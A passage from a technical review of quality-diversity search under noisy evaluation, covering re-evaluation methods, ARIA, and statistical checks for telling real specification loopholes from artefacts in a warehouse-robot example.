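Adaptive sampling seems to have failed on the harder tasks because it used so much of its budget for re-evaluation that it tested too few new robots. Extract-MAP-Elites can't devote too much of its budget to re-evaluation. On Walker and the arm with noisy descriptors, it also evaluated the robots in its final archive significantly more often than archive-sampling did, because it concentrated re-evaluation on the top robots in each cell.

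Flageat and colleagues recommend Extract-MAP-Elites as a first choice for a new noisy task, and the results support that for problems like theirs. However, all the tasks used simulated robots, and the same research group had developed several of the competing methods. Corrected QD-score also doesn't measure whether a robot behaves consistently. Extract-MAP-Elites ranks robots by fitness alone, so it can keep an erratic robot whose average fitness is good.

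The same idea improved Policy-Gradient-Assisted MAP-Elites, a method already in common use. This method makes some of its changes with reinforcement learning, which estimates what would raise the robot's reward, instead of relying only on random mutation. Flageat and colleagues added the extraction steps to it and compared the two versions on Walker, Ant and a running robot called HalfCheetah. The original tested 128 new robots per generation, while the extended version tested 96 new robots and re-evaluated 32 stored ones, so both used the same number of evaluations. The extended version had a higher corrected QD-score on all three tasks, so using those 32 evaluations to check stored robots helped more than using them to test new ones.

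Researchers have also begun to use the approach outside robotics. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes a QD system for language models that keeps earlier evaluations and periodically re-evaluates its elites, because the models' output varies.

### Searching for repeatable behaviour directly

Re-evaluation can identify the steadier of two robots but can't make either steadier. Grillotti and colleagues introduced the Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm (ARIA), which takes a finished archive and modifies its robots until they land in their cells more reliably.

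ARIA first evaluates each robot thousands of times to find the cell that contains its average descriptor. It then makes thousands of slightly altered copies, evaluates each one once and ranks them. Copies that land in the target cell rank above all the others, and the best of these have the highest fitness. Copies that miss rank by how close they came. The score is

$$o=\begin{cases}f & \text{if the copy lands in the cell}\\ f_{\min}-\lVert d-c\rVert & \text{if it misses,}\end{cases}$$

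where $f$ is the copy's fitness, $f_{\min}$ is the lowest possible fitness, $d$ is its descriptor and $c$ is the centre of the cell. ARIA shifts the robot's controller in the direction that the best copies suggest, and repeats. After improving the robots it has, it fills each empty cell by starting from a robot next door and training it to land in the new cell.

ARIA replaces each robot with an improved version of itself, not with a competing robot. The method assumes that small changes to a controller have gradual effects, because otherwise the ranking would give no useful direction.

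ARIA takes 100 steps per cell, and each step takes 4,096 evaluations on Ant, so one cell needs about 410,000 evaluations. For a grid of 1,024 cells, the total was up to 430 million. On one graphics processor, Ant took 10 hours and Walker took 18.5 hours, although Walker needed only 230 million evaluations. This was practical because the simulator ran many robots at once. A warehouse simulator that ran one evaluation at a time, at one second each, would need more than 13 years for 430 million evaluations.

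Grillotti and colleagues gave the simpler methods the same total budgets. The table shows the median corrected QD-score and a reproducibility total, the sum of each robot's probability of landing in its own cell. Fitness has a different scale on each task, so the two QD-score columns cannot be compared.

| Method | Ant: QD-score | Ant: reproducibility total | Walker: QD-score | Walker: reproducibility total |
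|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAP-Elites | 118 | 13 | 67 | 20 |
| Average of 32 evaluations | 307 | 33 | 169 | 124 |
| Average of 32, with a penalty for variance | 283 | 61 | 186 | 175 |
| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 766 | 454 | 81 | 562 |
| ARIA, starting from one good robot | 581 | 280 | 248 | 467 |

Plain MAP-Elites came last on Ant despite having about 420,000 evaluations per cell, so a bigger budget does not make up for evaluating each robot only once. Averaging improved both measures on both tasks, but its reproducibility total on Ant was still only 33, which is tiny for a grid of 1,024 cells.

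ARIA's results on Walker depend on where it starts. It made the slow walkers in a MAP-Elites archive far more reliable but hardly any better at walking. It had the best QD-score of all when it started from a single robot trained for high fitness. Grillotti and colleagues note that ARIA reduces variation in the descriptor but not in fitness. A warehouse robot could therefore drive 85 metres on every run while its margin still varied from safe to unsafe.

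Flageat and colleagues left ARIA out of the 2025 comparison because it needs so much computation, so no equal-budget test compares it with Extract-MAP-Elites. An engineer could apply ARIA to just a few cells of interest, but even ten cells would take about 4 million evaluations.

### Choosing between a better robot and a steadier one

More evaluations can't settle which robot to keep when one has higher fitness and another is more consistent. For instance, a fast gait may make a robot fall more often. Flageat and colleagues (2024) treat this as a trade-off in which neither solution is better until the user states a preference.

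A user can set the trade-off between performance and consistency with a weight. Suppose a robot's score is $f-ws$, where $f$ is its average margin, $s$ is the standard deviation of its distance in metres, and $w$ is the penalty per metre. One robot has a margin of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 8 metres, and another has a margin of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. With a weight of 0.01, their scores are 0.32 and 0.29, so the search keeps the first robot, but with a weight of 0.02, the scores are 0.24 and 0.28, so it keeps the second.

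Other methods rank one robot above another if it is at least as good on both fitness and steadiness and better on at least one. A search can also store several robots in each cell, from the fittest to the steadiest, and let the user choose at the end. All these methods need several evaluations of each robot, since a single evaluation doesn't show how much its results vary.

Flageat and colleagues report that their methods for searching with a stated preference between performance and consistency outperformed earlier methods for noisy tasks. They suggest that accounting for this trade-off preserves stepping stones that a search for performance alone would miss. This is compatible with their finding that searches could get stuck when consistency was required from the start, because a search that only gives consistency some weight can keep an erratic robot that is good enough in other ways.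 But when the goal is to find loopholes, a heavy penalty on variation could remove a real violation that appears on only some runs.

### One episode or fifty

Some recent work still evaluates each candidate only once. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) compares its method for finding good robot bodies with a MAP-Elites baseline. The baseline trained a separate controller for each of 4,000 bodies, using 5 million simulation steps per body, and then scored each trained robot on a single episode. The cells depended on the body's shape, which doesn't change between runs, so noise could not put a robot in the wrong cell. But a lucky episode could still make a worse body replace a better one.

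More episodes would have added very little computation here. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the length the researchers used to train their own method, 50 episodes take 50,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the training. Even 50 episodes would not account for luck in training, because training the same body again might produce a better or worse controller. Each retraining to check this would take another 5 million steps.

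In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) evaluated every candidate on 50 episodes before their version of MAP-Elites stored or rejected it. Their agents learned a series of small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. An agent scored zero if it failed, and faster successes scored higher. If an agent succeeds half the time and scores 0.8 when it does, its true average is 0.4, but a single episode would give it either 0.8 or 0. An average over 50 episodes would typically be within about 0.06 of 0.4.

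Here the repeated evaluations took up a much larger share of the computation, because each candidate was a mutated copy of an agent that had already learned the task, so the candidate itself needed no training. Testing 1,000 candidates took 50,000 episodes per archive, enough to test 50,000 candidates once each. The whole system, including its other steps for reusing old agents, took 1.3 times as long to run as continuing to train one agent.

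A staged test might achieve much the same result with fewer episodes. If every candidate had five episodes, and only the 300 most promising had another 45, the total would be 18,500 episodes instead of 50,000. Staged testing is riskier when searching for loopholes, because a robot that exploits one in 20 per cent of its episodes has about a one-in-three chance of showing no sign of it in the first five.

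## How can a real violation of intent be told from an artefact?

An engineer can run five checks on a suspicious entry, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The first is to repeat the run with new random seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator, so that the starting positions and disturbances change. The engineer can then recompute the specification independently, measure the behaviour with a second descriptor, remove the suspected trick and test again, and ask a person whether the behaviour defeats the purpose of the rules. Experiments support some of these steps individually, but the combination and the order are a proposal.

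The table applies the checks to four robots from the warehouse.

| | Cuts through the red zone | Touches the dock, then wanders at random | Circles beside the dock, then charges | Touches the dock, then crosses the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded result | Margin of +0.20 m | Distance over 90 m | Distance of 85 m | Distance of 84 m |
| 20 fresh runs | Margin averages about −0.3 m | Distance averages about 66 m | No change | No change |
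| Rules recomputed | Breaks one | Satisfies both | Satisfies both | Satisfies both |
| Floor squares visited | Not needed | Varies | About 8 | About 17 |
| Suspected trick removed | Not needed | Still uncharged without the wandering | Drives only 35 m, still charges | Charges if it stays on the pad |
| Verdict | Ordinary rule-breaking | Real violation, in the wrong cell | Harmless, with a gamed descriptor | Real violation |

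The wandering robot shows why an engineer should not delete an entry as soon as it fails a check. Its long distance was luck, so it belongs in a different cell. But it leaves the dock uncharged on every run, using the same loophole as the robot that crosses the building.

### Repeating the run and recomputing the rules

Re-running a solution reveals lucky scores and misplaced descriptors, but not errors or tricks that recur on every run. An average of 20 camera readings is typically within about 0.05 metres of the true value, which is easily enough to expose the red-zone robot. Re-evaluation has the strongest experimental support of these steps, since it removed most of the entries in the drone-swarm archive.

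Recomputing the specification catches some of those recurring errors. If a badly mounted camera added 0.5 metres to every reading, the red-zone robot would average +0.20 metres however often it ran. Recalculating from a laser scanner's position readings would give −0.3 metres. A separately written program can also expose programming mistakes, such as a red-zone check that stops after 60 seconds and passes a robot that enters the zone at 80 seconds.

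An engineer can also repeat the run in a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* cites evidence that the same driving test can give different results in different simulators. It also describes a framework called digital siblings, which runs a separate test search on each of two simulators and produces a map of test cases from each. If the simulators give different results, the engineer knows something is wrong but not which result to trust.

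Neither kind of recomputation can reveal that the rules omit charging, because both use the same rules. All three robots that exploit or merely satisfy the rules therefore pass.

### Measuring again and removing the trick

The circling robot's distance is accurate, so the engineer needs another measure of roaming. Suppose a program divides the floor into 5-metre squares and counts how many the robot enters. The circling robot enters about 8, most of them on its way to the dock, while a robot that drives 84 metres across the building enters about 17. The count is most useful if the search never had access to it, because a search can exploit several measures at once. When researchers evolved fooling images against the average confidence of three classifiers, the search found images that fooled all three. A second descriptor still misses tricks that affect both measurements. If the position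 sensor drifts while the robot stands still, both the distance and the number of squares go up.

The engineer can then remove the suspected trick and see what changes. Without its circles, the circling robot drives 35 metres and still charges, so the circles explain only the distance. For the other two, the engineer can remove everything except touching the dock and leaving early. Both still end up uncharged, which suggests they share one loophole. The same procedure could reduce 2,048 routes through the aisles to a single finding.

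Software engineers automate this procedure with delta debugging. The tool splits a failing test into parts, then runs each part alone and the test with that part removed. If a smaller version still fails, the tool continues from there. Otherwise, it splits the test more finely. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

This method breaks down when the same test sometimes passes and sometimes fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* adapts it by running the original test repeatedly, grouping the failures by type, and checking that each shorter test still produces the same type of failure. A faster version runs each candidate once at first and repeats it only when necessary. The researchers tested the method on an industrial lift system and a simulated wheeled robot. In all six lift scenarios, the shortened tests reproduced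 the failure more often than the originals. For the faster version, the median reproduction rate was 100 per cent on two of the robot's three circuits and above 80 per cent on the other. The researchers attribute this to removing parts of the test that added randomness without contributing to the failure.

These experiments shortened the inputs to a system, such as passengers' lift requests. Cutting a behaviour out of a trained controller is harder, and the controller may fail afterwards for an unrelated reason. In their NHL 26 study, Fuchs and colleagues warn of a similar problem when testing a fix, because a small change to the goalkeeper can disrupt a trained attacker even if the exploit remains. Running the search again doesn't show whether the exploit is gone either, because two runs on the same version of the game each found a strategy the other missed. Playtesters therefore have to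 imitate the original exploit by hand.

### Asking a person

Only someone who knows the purpose of the rules can decide whether a robot violates it. How the engineer asks the question matters, because people are poor at judging formal rules by reading them.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with 62 people, using rules written in signal temporal logic, the language of the warehouse specification. Each person saw 30 situations from a simple game of capture the flag, with a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could follow them. Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

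Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the kind of mistake a loophole search is meant to expose. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

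It seems better to show the author of the rules a video of the robot and its battery level, and ask whether this is the behaviour they wanted. This is an inference, since Siu and colleagues did not test how well people judge recorded behaviour. Such judgements would not be perfectly reliable either. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) notes that experts' verdicts on driving tests depend on their experience and can be subjective. If two reviewers answered separately, their disagreements would at least show which cases are unclear. Reviewers can also miss a violation that leaves no sign in the video or the battery record.

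### A violation on one run in fifty

The hardest entry to judge is a robot that usually behaves well. Suppose it parks and charges on 98 per cent of runs, but on the other 2 per cent it rolls off the pad early and stays uncharged, while still satisfying both rules. An engineer who ran it 20 more times and kept only violations that recurred would have about a 67 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong and discarding this one.

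A method that makes robots behave more consistently, such as ARIA from Grillotti and colleagues, could remove the violation. If rolling off the pad changes the distance enough to put the robot in another cell, ARIA would favour versions that never roll off, which improves the robot but removes the evidence of a loophole.

Alternatively, the engineer can estimate how often the violation occurs. This robot would roll off the pad about ten times in 500 fresh runs, which would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 4 per cent for the rate. These runs should use the original robot, because a shortened version may fail more often.

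If the fresh runs show no violations at all, they still set an upper limit on the rate. When a violation has probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

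If the true rate were higher than this, all $n$ runs would be clean less than 5 per cent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a report of no complications. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

Whether a limit is low enough depends on how often the robots will run. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 20 trips a day makes 7.3 million trips a year.

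| Fresh runs with no violation | Highest rate still plausible | Violations a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 73,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7,300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 73 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 7 |

The limit applies only to the conditions in the test. If every run starts from the same corner, it doesn't cover robots that start elsewhere. The limit also depends on the program that looks for violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were when a study reports zero events. If the program never reads the battery level, 3,000 clean runs are no evidence about charging.

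An engineer who tests many robots needs a higher confidence level for each limit. With 100 robots, up to five of the 95 per cent limits would, on average, be too low by chance. To be 95 per cent confident in all 100 together, the engineer needs 99.95 per cent confidence in each, which raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $7.6/n$.

### Why the discovery run doesn't count

An estimate of how often a robot violates the intent should exclude the run that revealed the violation. Suppose a search evaluates 10,000 robots once each, and each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the intent on any run. On average, one robot will do so during the search. The engineer runs that robot 99 more times and sees no more violations. Including the discovery run gives one violation in 100 runs, or 1 per cent, which is 100 times the true rate. Excluding it gives no violations in 99 runs and an upper limit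 of about 3 per cent, which is far above the true rate but consistent with it.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this error circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to select a finding and to test it, so that noise in the selection inflates the result. The paper recommends choosing the criteria in advance or testing on separate data. For the warehouse, the engineer should decide how many fresh runs to do and what counts as a violation before starting. If the search evaluated a robot several times before storing it, all those evaluations affected the selection and none should count towards the test.

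### Estimating extremely rare events

Plain repetition is impractical when violations are very rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 episodes of training, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers had too few failures to learn what caused them, so they trained a failure predictor on related agents that failed more often. Earlier versions of a warehouse controller might serve the same purpose.

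A predictor helps an engineer find failures, but a search that concentrates on likely failures no longer shows how common they are. Importance sampling corrects for this. The engineer makes the event more likely in the simulator, then gives each run a weight that reflects how much less likely it would normally be:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated rate, and $v_i$ is 1 if run $y_i$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The normal probability of the run is $p(y_i)$, and its probability in the altered simulator is $q(y_i)$.

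Suppose a robot in a simulator rolls off the pad only when a wheel slips, which normally happens on one run in 10,000. The engineer makes the wheel slip on half of the runs, so each run with a slip has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. If 100 of 1,000 runs end in a violation, the estimated rate is $0.1\times0.0002$, or one in 50,000. Without the change, it would take about 50,000 runs on average to see one violation. However, the robot might also leave early when another robot approaches the pad. If the altered simulator never included other robots, the estimate would omit those violations.

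Choosing what to alter is harder when a violation depends on a long series of events. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two algorithms that learn how to change the probabilities at each step based on the system's state. The algorithms were more accurate than several existing methods on a control task.

Similar methods work for language models, whose rare behaviour comes from random choices of words. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's weights to make a chosen event more common, then corrected the estimate for the change. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true rates they could establish by other means. For one family of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as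 efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples from the smaller model, an average of 95 per cent of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million came within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. Such estimates are only precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, not from one in 5 million.

### Two grids instead of one

Better descriptors can reduce the number of misleading entries before any checking begins. An engineer who is unsure which descriptors matter can use several sets in one search. *Quality Diversity* describes a version of MAP-Elites with a separate grid for each set. It takes equal numbers of parents from each grid and considers every new candidate for every grid, so a candidate may enter one grid, more than one or none.

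For the warehouse, one grid could record distance and time near the shelves, and another could record time on the pad and the direction the robot faces there. Two grids of 100 cells have 200 cells, while a single grid with all four descriptors would need 10,000. The robot that backs onto the pad and never charges might be replaced in the distance grid by a robot with the same route, but it could keep its place in the pad grid.

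The researchers compared 15 search methods on three mazes, where the goal was to find good robots with varied directions of travel. The most consistent method was a form of novelty search that looked for new end positions and new directions together. It was among the best on QD-score in all three mazes, although on the hardest one it only tied with a search that used end position alone. Combining descriptors is a disadvantage if variety is not the aim. The best searches with end position alone made significantly more progress through the hardest maze than those that also used direction.

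To test whether a descriptor leads towards good solutions, the researchers suggest running novelty search with that descriptor alone and checking whether it beats a plain search for fitness. In the warehouse, an engineer could use this to check whether varying the time on the pad leads to robots that satisfy the rules. The test would not show whether the descriptor separates one loophole from another.

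### Learned descriptors and models of interest

A program can also learn descriptors from data. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) tested AURORA, which compresses a robot's raw sensor readings into a few numbers and uses them as the descriptor. AURORA alternates between searching for new robots and retraining the compression program. After each retraining, it recalculates the descriptor of every stored robot, as described in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022). In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with hand-made descriptors.

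Learning descriptors from data saves the engineer from choosing them, but it doesn't make the differences between them meaningful. A program trained to compress a warehouse robot's path into a few numbers and then reconstruct it would probably use most of those numbers for the route through the aisles, because routes vary most. Retraining can also change a robot's descriptor when its behaviour has stayed the same, so the engineer needs a fixed measure to check against.

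*AutoQD* uses a fuller description, based on how often a controller visits each situation and what it does there, which under standard assumptions identifies the controller's behaviour completely. But a complete description still distinguishes all 2,048 routes, and it gives no reason to treat the difference between charging and not charging as more important than any other difference.

People can supply that reason. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) learned a descriptor from people's answers and used it with MAP-Elites on simulated tasks. The learned descriptor matched human requirements much better than descriptors learned from data alone. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues also did better with human feedback than with existing unsupervised methods, and about as well as with hand-made descriptors. Neither result shows that feedback would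 reveal an unforeseen loophole. If people compared videos of warehouse robots without seeing the battery level, the program could learn about routes from their answers, but not about charging.

A language model can replace some of this human judgement. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used one to choose tasks for a learning agent, to avoid endless small variations on tasks the agent had already learned. The method assumes that such models have learned what people find interesting from what people write. It worked better than choosing tasks at random or by the agent's rate of learning alone. A similar model might classify two laps of the shelves and three laps as much the same.

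A model that scores interest might also give a low score to the touch-and-go robot, since driving to a dock and leaving again looks dull. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) similarly objects that a model of human interest may overlook progress in areas that human intuition has not explored. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of mathematics problems. The models captured some aspects of people's judgements but generally not how much those judgements varied. Reasoning models' ratings of difficulty and interest had a correlation of at least 0.9, whereas people's were not highly correlated. A model's interest score is therefore better for deciding which entries to review first than which to delete.

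### Should a search reject absurd behaviour?

A gate is a test that a candidate must pass before the search stores it, such as the minimal criterion in novelty search or MoDA's quality threshold for text. A gate for sensible behaviour could remove exploits along with artefacts, because many of both look absurd. For example, a gate that required a walking robot to use its feet would have removed the elbow-walker.

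Dharna and colleagues describe the second game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo played its famous move 37 on the fifth line of the board, although players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Some people thought the person placing the stones had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, but a gate based on expert opinion would have rejected it. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, so a filter that rejects strange solutions is likely to remove some of each.

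The best reply is to limit what a gate may test. A validity gate can check that the simulation finished, that the robot never passed through a wall or exceeded 1 metre per second, and that the records are complete. A specification gate can check that the recomputed margin is positive. Neither gate requires the behaviour to make sense. The touch-and-go robot passes both, while the red-zone robot fails the specification gate because its margin is not positive.

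Some filtering is necessary, and it may become more important as systems improve. Riccio and Tonella cite their earlier finding that invalid inputs made up a larger share of the apparent errors when the classifier under test was better. A plausible reason is that a better classifier makes fewer real errors for the search to find.

However, a validity test can unintentionally become a plausibility test. The automatic validator that rejected readable digits because of their backgrounds was testing how closely they resembled the training pictures. A rule that discards inconsistent results would similarly remove rare violations from a loophole search. In the self-driving test selection study, the researchers discarded the 1 to 5 per cent of tests that gave inconsistent results, which was reasonable for building a clean set of training data.

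Another option is to exclude only behaviour that someone has already reviewed. RAID lets playtesters start with a list of known strategies, including exploits that the studio can't fix yet and ways of scoring that it considers legitimate. Later attackers earn nothing for repeating them. This avoids having to judge what looks sensible, but the search can miss a new exploit that counts as similar to a listed strategy. If a legitimate wrist shot is on the list, the search will also exclude an exploit that uses a wrist shot from within 2 metres of the same place.

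None of these studies compared gates by counting how many known exploits each one removed, so the case for narrow gates relies on these examples and on reasoning. Until someone makes that comparison, it is safer for a gate to sort candidates than to delete them. For example, a robot that drives through a solid shelf reveals a fault in the simulator rather than a loophole in the charging rules. That fault could invalidate other results, so the candidate belongs on a separate list for whoever maintains the simulator.
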